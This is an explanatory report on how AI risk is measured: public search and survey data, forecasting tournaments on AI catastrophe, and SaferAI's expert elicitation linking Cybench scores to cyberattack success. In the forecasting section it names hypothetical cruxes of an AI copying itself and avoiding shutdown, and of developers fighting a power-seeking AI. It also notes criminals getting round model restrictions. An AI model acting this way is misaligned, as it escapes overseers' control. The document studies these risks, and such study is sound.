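Search data are more reliable as a measure of what is on people's minds, which political scientists call issue salience. The usual measure of salience is a survey question about the most important problem facing the country. In 2013, Jonathan Mellon compared American searches with answers to Gallup's version of that question. He found that searches could stand in for the survey on some issues, including immigration, terrorism and fuel prices, but not on others.

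Moon and Barlev cite research in which searches about boredom in Britain closely followed answers to YouGov polls, with a correlation of 0.85. Both measures rose during the first Covid lockdown. When Moon and Barlev extended the search series, they found a far larger jump on 5 June 2023. It occurred because that day's answer to Wordle, a popular word puzzle, was "ennui". Without the survey or a look at the related searches, a researcher might have mistaken the jump for a sharp rise in boredom.

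The evidence for AI is much weaker. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines searches for 20 AI-related terms into one index and compares it with the share of Americans who told Pew Research Center pollsters that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation is 0.57, but it is based on only three points in time. Three pairs of random numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 60% of the time.

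Even a perfect match would only have shown that searches measure awareness. People can look up AI without being worried about it, and those who are worried don't necessarily expect a catastrophe.

### What surveys find

Surveys can ask about each of these separately. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI, concerned* (2026) reports answers from 3,488 adults in June 2026, drawn from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling of home addresses. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers similar ground. The table adds a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025 and a Gallup survey of workers in early 2026:

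| What the question measures | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (Gallup, 2026) | They are somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI | 70% |
| Concern (Pew Research Center, 2026) | More use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 52% |
| Overall judgement (Gallup, 2026) | AI does more harm than good | 39% |
| Belief in danger (Mulcrone, on Pew's 2025 survey) | AI's risks for society are high | 57% |
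| Danger to oneself (Gallup, 2026) | AI is somewhat or very likely to eliminate their own job | 19% |

Most Americans are worried about AI, but most do not think it does more harm than good, so a campaigner and a company could each truthfully cite a majority. Much of the difference comes from the middle option. In Pew's survey, 37% felt equally concerned and excited, and in Gallup's, 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Only 9% chose the favourable answer in each survey.

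Poll results about AI and jobs can depend heavily on which answers respondents are offered. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 10 years, while Pew found that 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20. It would be odd for more people to expect losses within 10 years than within 20, but 14% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure. Among those who gave a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs, so the gap largely disappears if Gallup gave people no easy way to say they didn't know. Far fewer people expect to lose their own job, which is consistent with these results because AI could eliminate many jobs and still spare most workers.

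People who answer "high risk" can also have different risks in mind. When Pew asked people in 2025 to explain in their own words why they rated the risks as high, the most common worry was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. A chart would count people who give that reason as believing in AI risk, but their worry is quite different from loss of control.

Answers also vary between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* finds that most adults in 25 countries have heard of AI and that people are generally more concerned than excited. The AI Index for 2025 gave a more positive impression, citing an Ipsos survey in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Asking about products encourages people to think of uses such as translation apps, whereas Pew's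 question mentions concern. Ipsos also surveyed people online, and in countries such as China its respondents are more urban and educated than the general population.

Public concern about AI has not followed capability very closely. Pew's measure of concern rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizons rose about 200-fold. Although Pew's overall figure was flat, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Gallup's measure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39%.

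### Warnings of catastrophe and present harms

Some critics think talk of extinction makes people care less about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked videos. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five short news items about either catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

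People who read about catastrophe became slightly more inclined to think AI could cause one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests and did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

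In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones. They rated the two as about equally serious if they happened, which is strange because the catastrophic harms included human extinction. Perhaps people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. They can't show whether the claim holds for governments and funders, whose time and money are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

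Events in 2023, when warnings of extinction first received wide coverage, give some support to both sides. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with catastrophic ones. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few days earlier, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its 2021 grant. None of this shows what the critics' causes would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

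### Whether hype makes the risk smaller

Interest in AI rises when companies release products. Search Engine Journal reports that Google's Gemini was the top trending search worldwide in 2025 and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was sixth. Google explains that these lists rank the searches that grew fastest, not the most common ones. News coverage can also increase searches. Brookings' *Views of AI robots and automation based on internet search data* cites a study in which more coverage of a false rumour about Barack Obama's religion led to more searches.

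A rise in searches provides almost no evidence about AI risk beyond the event that caused it. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, his reasons were evidence about risk, but the searches for him that followed added no further evidence.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's social harms, and the linguist Emily Bender go further and say that the industry manufactures the excitement. They and two colleagues responded to a 2023 call for a pause in AI development by arguing that talk of all-powerful AI exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and of paradise as two versions of the same sales pitch.

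Their argument works against anyone who cites public excitement or AI executives' warnings as proof of danger. A company that says its product is powerful enough to threaten humanity is also telling investors that the product is powerful. An observer who sees only public excitement can't tell what caused it, and the same is true of investors' enthusiasm.

Hype is not evidence of safety either. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and marketing would produce the same excitement whether the risk was high or low. Neither seeing the excitement nor learning that marketing caused it should change her estimate. If she had already raised her estimate because of the excitement, she should return it to 10% when she learns the cause. To go below 10%, she needs evidence about the systems themselves, such as tests showing that they are weak or easy to control.

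*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions critics' claim that warnings of extinction increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment first, which then made more people worry about where AI was heading. The paper acknowledges that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

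*Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Someone who accepts this can agree with Bender about the marketing and still want the risk investigated. The argument is a weaker reply to the critics' complaint about priorities, because many unlikely disasters could deserve attention by this standard and they can't all come first.

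### From attention to political action

Public attention could still matter to AI risk if it led governments to tighten safeguards. Searches can predict political behaviour. Moon and Barlev describe research which found that in parts of the United States where people searched more often for racist slurs, Obama did worse in 2008 than earlier elections would suggest. The estimated loss was about 4% of the popular vote. Searches for "AI safety" may be weaker evidence of people's attitudes, because people may make them for a job, an essay or a news story, while few people search for a slur without some prejudice.

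No comparable study seems to link searches about AI to votes, protests or laws. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They find that concern rises more when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Their evidence on messages comes from what people say in tests, which may not match what they do at an election.

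By contrast, the researchers in the Cybernews study thought that lawmakers' actions had caused the searches. If they were right, a government that treated the rise in searches as public pressure would have been reacting partly to news coverage of its own actions.

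## Forecasts of progress compared with forecasts of risk

Surveys of the public record how people feel about AI. In forecasting tournaments, people make numerical predictions about what AI will do, and the organisers can later score some of the predictions. Unlike survey answers, these scores can be used to test whether measures of progress are good guides to risk. If they are, people who predict progress well should agree more about the risk than people who predict it badly. Most of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts.

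### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with proven records of predicting short-term events. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone and then discussed the questions online, superforecasters with other superforecasters and specialists with other specialists. The institute then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged groups debated again and submitted new forecasts.

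The institute promised prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped other people forecast. Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, for later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting what the other superforecasters and specialists will say.

Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, gives the median estimates below from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists. Here, "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

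| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and four months of discussion did not bring the groups to agreement. They disagreed less about what to do. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

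People with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI specialists. This is weak evidence that the risk is low. The top fifth of specialists was only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from guessing one another's answers, which is easier in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Reciprocal scoring also rewards knowing the prevailing opinion, whether or not it is right.

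Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little reason to fear embarrassment on distant questions. The lack of feedback on these questions also protects forecasters whose estimates are far too low.

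Even in 2100, there will be little evidence about which group's extinction forecast was better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that if humanity survives, forecasts of 3% and 0.4% will both look fine. Someone who now gives the two groups' medians equal credence should raise their credence in the lower one from 50% to only about 50.7% after 78 years without an extinction. The testable questions in the tournament are therefore the short-term ones.

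### How far forecasters underestimated AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
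|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that in 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win its first gold medal in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the specialists did.

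*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with similar results, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

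Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen production. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. This may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall, a result reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

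Individual forecasters, on average, did not beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, and the median forecast did not clearly beat it either. Many of the questions suited such a rule because they concerned things that change slowly or rare events that did not occur. Still, extrapolating the trend may predict an indicator's value in two years as well as a panel of experts would.

### What a missing correlation can show

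The institute then checked whether the more accurate participants thought the long-term risks were higher or lower. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament therefore doesn't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried about AI.

The result does not rule out a strong link between forecasting skill and views on risk in the wider population, because the tournament could easily have missed one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the correlation among adults in general is 0.5. The tournament admitted mostly skilled people, and if their skill varied only 40% as much as the public's, the correlation among them would be about 0.23. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill imperfectly. If half the variation in scores were luck, the observed correlation would drop to about 0.16. With 118 people, roughly the number in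 the table of AI estimates, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be statistically significant.

The range of skill within the tournament seems to have been narrow. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Accuracy here also covered all the resolved questions, including those about hydrogen and bioweapons, so a person could score well overall and still be poor at forecasting AI. The four AI outcomes in the table would make a very short test on their own, and they are related. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have been wrong on all four, so they provide less evidence about skill than four unrelated questions would.

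A correlation of this kind also doesn't measure agreement. It would be zero if the accurate forecasters gave similar risk estimates near the middle while the inaccurate ones scattered widely on both sides. To find out whether people who predict progress well agree more about risk, the institute would have to compare the spread of risk estimates among accurate and inaccurate forecasters.

The specialists underestimated AI progress less than the other group did, and they also thought AI more dangerous. But the two groups differed in many other ways. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

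### Searching for the facts that divide people

Some critics of the tournament thought the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over dozens of questions. He also said he didn't notice any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, though the institute says its specialists included well-published researchers from leading laboratories.

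In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people and one subject, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The institute chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

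The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. By the end both groups could state the other side's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, a reason that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments.

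A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* concluded that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to move clever people with good forecasting records. That would be more persuasive if the records were for similar questions. As Rosenberg and colleagues note, most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and several of the participants concerned about AI risk also had strong records on short-term questions.

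The study's main purpose was to find cruxes, here meaning events that people could check by 2030 and that would most change their estimates of the risk. Participants and staff suggested about 250 events and forecast the 33 most promising. For each, people estimated how likely the event was and what the risk would be if it happened.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, and concerned participants would worry less if years of progress went by without it. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

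Expected changes like this have to be modest, because a person's possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who puts the risk at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not, which averages to her present estimate (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that he will one day put it above 1%.

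The arithmetic does not explain which cruxes were weak. The weak cruxes included near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities. Rising benchmark scores would do little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups, because both already expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

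### Events that would change an estimate most

The institute also interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find informative events. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned their responses into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, most of them sceptical about AI risk, then estimated how the answer to each question would change their probability that AI causes extinction by 2100.

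The scores combine the size of the change with the chance that it happens, so an alarming event that a forecaster thinks almost impossible gets a low score. A score of 100% would mean that the answer was as informative as knowing whether extinction will occur. These ranked highest in a comparison with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites:

| Event | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
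| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away important rights or freedoms from many people in a country | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to fight an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens able to cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

Under the full definitions, the event about rights would occur, for example, if AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The power-seeking event would occur only if developers spent more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that had done something like infiltrate key systems or manipulate people.

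Only one of the five, revenue, resembles the usual indicators of progress. The popular questions from the websites scored far lower. The question of whether a computer would pass a well-known version of the Turing test scored 0.27%, and the question of whether AI would match human intelligence scored 0.14%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

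Eight people produced these scores, often in quick judgements about very unlikely events, so the exact order means little. Forecasters may also mispredict how a shocking event would change their views. The experts in the study, who were more worried, cared more about whether researchers had succeeded in making AI follow human intentions. In the 2023 study, too, sceptics mostly looked for lethal technologies or power-seeking AI systems, while concerned participants looked to alignment research. The same news may therefore change one group's mind but not the other's.

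### Forecasts since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. The institute had to correct how it reported one of the first results. It had asked panellists to predict other panellists' views on scenarios for the speed of AI progress, but presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

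In spring 2026 the panel again forecast the level AI would reach by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' forecast rose from 7.86 the previous summer to 8.06. The superforecasters' forecast rose nearly twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

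Panellists also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. For forecasters who had allowed for a doubling in eight months, most of that increase happened within three weeks.

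Cotra had a similar experience. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the faster recent trend continued, and gave a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours.

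METR then published a noisy estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The model had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. By 5 March she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

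She also suspected that the unit might stop making sense at that length. A year-long software project usually consists of shorter jobs that different people can do in parallel. Agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might therefore be able to make progress on projects of almost any size.

GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week, measured on newer tasks, is well above her January median. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon is still just inside her range, and her March correction may have gone too far. Her median was still too low because, like many forecasters in 2022, she gave too much weight to the long-run trend and too little to the recent acceleration.

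It is less clear that such surprises have changed anyone's view of the risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, they mostly kept their estimates. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later.

The panel first reported on catastrophic risk in detail in mid-2026, so its answers cannot show a change either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. Catastrophe has the same definition as in 2022,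 when the AI specialists' median was 12%. Different people answered in 2022 and 2026, so experts have not necessarily become less worried, but there is no sign that four years of faster-than-expected progress have raised their estimates.

For smaller disasters, however, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an event caused by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

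Superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts. They expect AI to reliably do eight-hour software tasks in 2028, two years earlier than experts do, and they expect general AI slightly earlier too. Yet 70% of them think AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts. People can expect fast progress without being pessimistic about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel foresaw a ten-year increase in life expectancy as a benefit of the rapid scenario.

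### Speed and what follows from it

A survey after the 2022 tournament allows a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement about risk is really about progress. The institute asked participants to suppose that advanced AI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the chance of extinction again. Hadshar gives the medians, and the last column divides the specialists' figure by the superforecasters':

| Assumption | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
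|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AI can fully replace human labour by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| The world economy grows over 15% in a year by 2070 | 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| AI can fully replace human labour by 2070 | 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

(The first row differs from the tournament's main results because not everyone answered the survey.)

A ninefold gap amounts to 3.2 doublings. If both groups assume that AI can replace human labour by 2070, the gap shrinks by about a fifth, to 2.6 doublings. Under the assumption about economic growth, it shrinks by half. In percentage points, however, the gap widens from about 1.8 points to 5 under the first assumption and to 2 under the second. Agreement about progress could therefore make the disagreement about risk look larger to someone who subtracts one estimate from the other.

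On this evidence, between a fifth and a half of the disagreement was about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, and the rest was about what it would do. The range is rough because fewer than 25 specialists answered, and because two people who both assume "by 2070" can still have very different dates in mind.

The panel's answers suggest something similar. Its experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress would. But the final estimates of the sceptics and concerned participants in 2023 differed by a factor of about 170. If the sceptics' estimate were multiplied by five, the concerned group's would still be more than 30 times higher. The institute had chosen these participants because they disagreed, so the gap among experts in general is smaller.

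Part of the disagreement about the consequences of AI progress is also about how quickly they will come, which no benchmark measures. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most kinds of work by 2100. They nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad.

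This fits Cotra's suspicion that people who are not very worried about AI expect it to transform the physical world slowly. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well governments and companies would respond. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

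## Turning a test score into a probability of harm

A risk model lists the steps from an AI capability to a harm and gives each step its own probability or size, whereas a participant in a forecasting tournament gives one number for the whole sequence. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most explicit attempts to estimate the values for each step from benchmark scores. Hardly any data exist for most of the steps, so its researchers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining numerical judgements from specialists.

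### From Cybench to one step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, began with one step of a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large American company for money. The scenario has six parts: how many such groups exist, how often each one tries, the chances of success at three successive stages, and the damage from a successful attack. The step they studied is the middle stage, in which the group has to produce and install working malicious software.

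Forecasters in another study had put a group's chance of succeeding at this stage at 25% without AI. The new study examined how much a language model would raise that chance, depending on how well the model did on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. The difficulty of each exercise is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Models that fail the quick exercises rarely solve the slow ones, so the hardest exercise a model can solve is a fair summary of its level. In late 2024, leading models reliably solved most exercises that had taken the fastest team up to about half an hour.

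The researchers picked five exercises, ranging in length from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and invited 20 specialists in AI and cybersecurity. Eleven accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left halfway through. The researchers discarded the answers of two more who had misunderstood the question, which left complete answers from five.

The workshop took two hours online, with participants split into two groups. For each exercise, they had 15 minutes to read a description, write down an estimate, see and discuss their group's estimates, and revise their own. The discussion was meant to expose misunderstandings, and participants didn't have to agree. One participant's estimate for the easiest exercise fell from 75% to 30%.

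These are the averages of the final estimates, worked out from the published answers:

| Time the fastest human team took on the hardest exercise the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

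Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time raised the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that models that saturate Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. Agents now solve 93% of the cybersecurity problems that the AI Index cites, so today's models probably belong near the bottom of the table.

The 58% in the last row is an average, and nobody in the workshop gave an estimate close to it. The three remaining members of group A said 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both said 38%. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model, and that the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real attacks are messy. METR's critics make the same argument about time horizons. The workshop's estimates show the size of the disagreement, with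 group A expecting the best model to add 47 percentage points to the criminals' chances and group B expecting it to add 13.

Participants discussed the exercises only within their own group, and each group settled on its own line of reasoning, so the five sets of answers may be closer to two independent opinions than to five.

The study has other weaknesses, most of which it reports. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each exercise because the exercises came in order of difficulty. They also wanted to know how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve an exercise every time or only once. Some exercises take people a long time because the work is tedious. One participant gave that reason for rating a model that could do the two-hour exercise as slightly less useful than one that could do the 42-minute exercise.

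Everyone also had to assume that the criminals had full use of the model, either by getting round its restrictions or by having their own copy, so the estimates leave out the effect of safeguards. If a developer's restrictions kept half of the criminal groups from using the model (an invented figure), and those groups still succeeded 25% of the time without it, the overall chance of success would be about 42% instead of 58%.

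### Modelling a whole attack

In December 2025 SaferAI published a method for the rest of the chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks alone. The researchers kept a small set that was realistic and that showed the different ways AI might help.
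2. Divide each scenario into parameters that an expert can estimate, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage. Very small stages are easier to estimate one at a time, but a finely divided model is likely to miss some of the routes an attacker could take.
3. Estimate every parameter without AI, mainly from records of past attacks. As a check, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three.
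4. Match each parameter with a benchmark whose tasks resemble it. The best models must still score well below the maximum, because a saturated benchmark would assign the same risk to every new model.
5. Ask experts what each parameter would be at about five levels of capability, represented by benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each level they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
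6. Combine the answers by simulation. A computer picks a random value for each parameter from one expert's ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this many times with different experts and values.

For a simple scenario, each run of the simulation calculates

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × p₁ × p₂ × … × damage per success

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the chances of getting through each stage. If attackers can pass a stage by either of two independent routes, with chances *a* and *b*, their chance of passing it is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two routes with a 20% chance each give 36%. If AI doubles the chance on one of them to 40%, the total rises only to 52%.

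One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and the relevant field. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its answers closely matched those of one of the two human groups from the Cybench workshop. This is weak evidence that a model can stand in for experts, because the two groups ended 34 points apart and a match with either would have looked like success.

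### An invented example

Suppose criminals use one kind of attack against mid-sized firms. All the numbers here are invented. The last column shows how far the yearly damage moves when one parameter varies and the other two stay at their most likely values:

| Parameter | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 60 | 100 | 140 | $3 million to $7 million |
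| Chance of success | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | $2.5 million to $7.5 million |
| Average damage per success | $0.2 million | $1 million | $7.8 million | $1 million to $39 million |

The most likely values give 100 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $5 million a year. A simulation would give a higher average. Murray and colleagues describe quantities such as damage with a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

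For simplicity, let all three parameters follow this distribution. The means for attempts and success then equal their most likely values, but the mean damage per success is $2 million because its range extends much further above the most likely value than below it. The simulated average is therefore $10 million, twice the figure calculated from the most likely values.

Learning the true average damage would remove about 82% of the variance (the usual measure of spread) in the simulated totals, compared with about 8% for the true chance of success and about 5% for the true number of attempts. The remaining 5% comes from the way the three multiply together.

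Suppose a new model does much better on a cybersecurity benchmark, and experts conclude that it doubles the chance of success to 10%. Average yearly damage then doubles to $20 million. But with the other parameters at their most likely values, the total could range from $2 million to $78 million depending on the damage per success, which the benchmark does not measure.

In a case like this, the estimate that a model doubles the damage is much more reliable than any total in dollars, because the uncertainty about damage affects the figures before and after equally. The ratio may be all a company needs to decide whether a new model is worse than the last one, but a regulator with a limit in dollars needs the total.

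### Where the estimates are weakest

American aviation rules require that failures which would bring down an aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that number because they have long records of how aircraft and their parts fail. Records of harm from AI are sparse, so risk models have to rely on expert judgement instead. Nuclear regulators also use expert elicitation for rare accidents, but the plants they study change much more slowly than AI models do. Averaging several experts' estimates reduces individual errors but can't correct a mistake they all share.

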